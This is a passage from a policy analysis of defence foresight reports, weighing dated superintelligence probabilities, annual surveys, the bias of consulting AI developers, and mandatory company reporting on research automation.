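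A dated probability, such as "a 15% chance of superintelligence by 2040", would help a planner set a budget and would show whether the estimate had changed by the next edition. But Dear's bracketed numbers are one person's opinions, and writing them as percentages doesn't make them better founded. A ministry would also have to defend its figure to the press and to allies, so it might choose a safe one. Publishing a range, with separate figures for 2030 and 2035, would reduce the false precision and give readers something to check before 2040.

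The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* is the fifth edition of an annual series, so readers can track how opinion changes. The share of respondents expecting China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years rose from 50% to 65% to 70% across three surveys. Annual answers can also reflect recent news too heavily. The share expecting the war in Ukraine to end largely on Russia's terms fell from 47% to 34% in a single year, a large shift for a question about the next ten years. Repeating GST 7 every year, with its visits to 40 countries, would be impractical. Updating only the pages on AI would be feasible, but the other sections would still rely on older assumptions about the technology.

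**AI developers among those consulted.** Segal says in *The AI Balance of Power* that the companies that build the models hold most of the knowledge about their strengths and weaknesses. Chan and colleagues make the same point about automated research, where much of the evidence exists only inside the companies. Consulting them introduces bias, because a company that sells AI to armed forces, or needs investors to believe in superintelligence, has reasons to make it sound close. Kapoor and colleagues add that many AI chief executives overlook the organisational obstacles, which defence officials know best. Inviting critics as well would help to balance the developers' views.

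Asking the companies for measurements would help more than asking them for predictions. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on, for example, how much of a company's research is done by AI and how quickly its systems are becoming more efficient. A foresight team with five years of such figures could see whether progress was speeding up. But most of the leading developers are American, so a British team would depend on the goodwill of those companies or of the US government.
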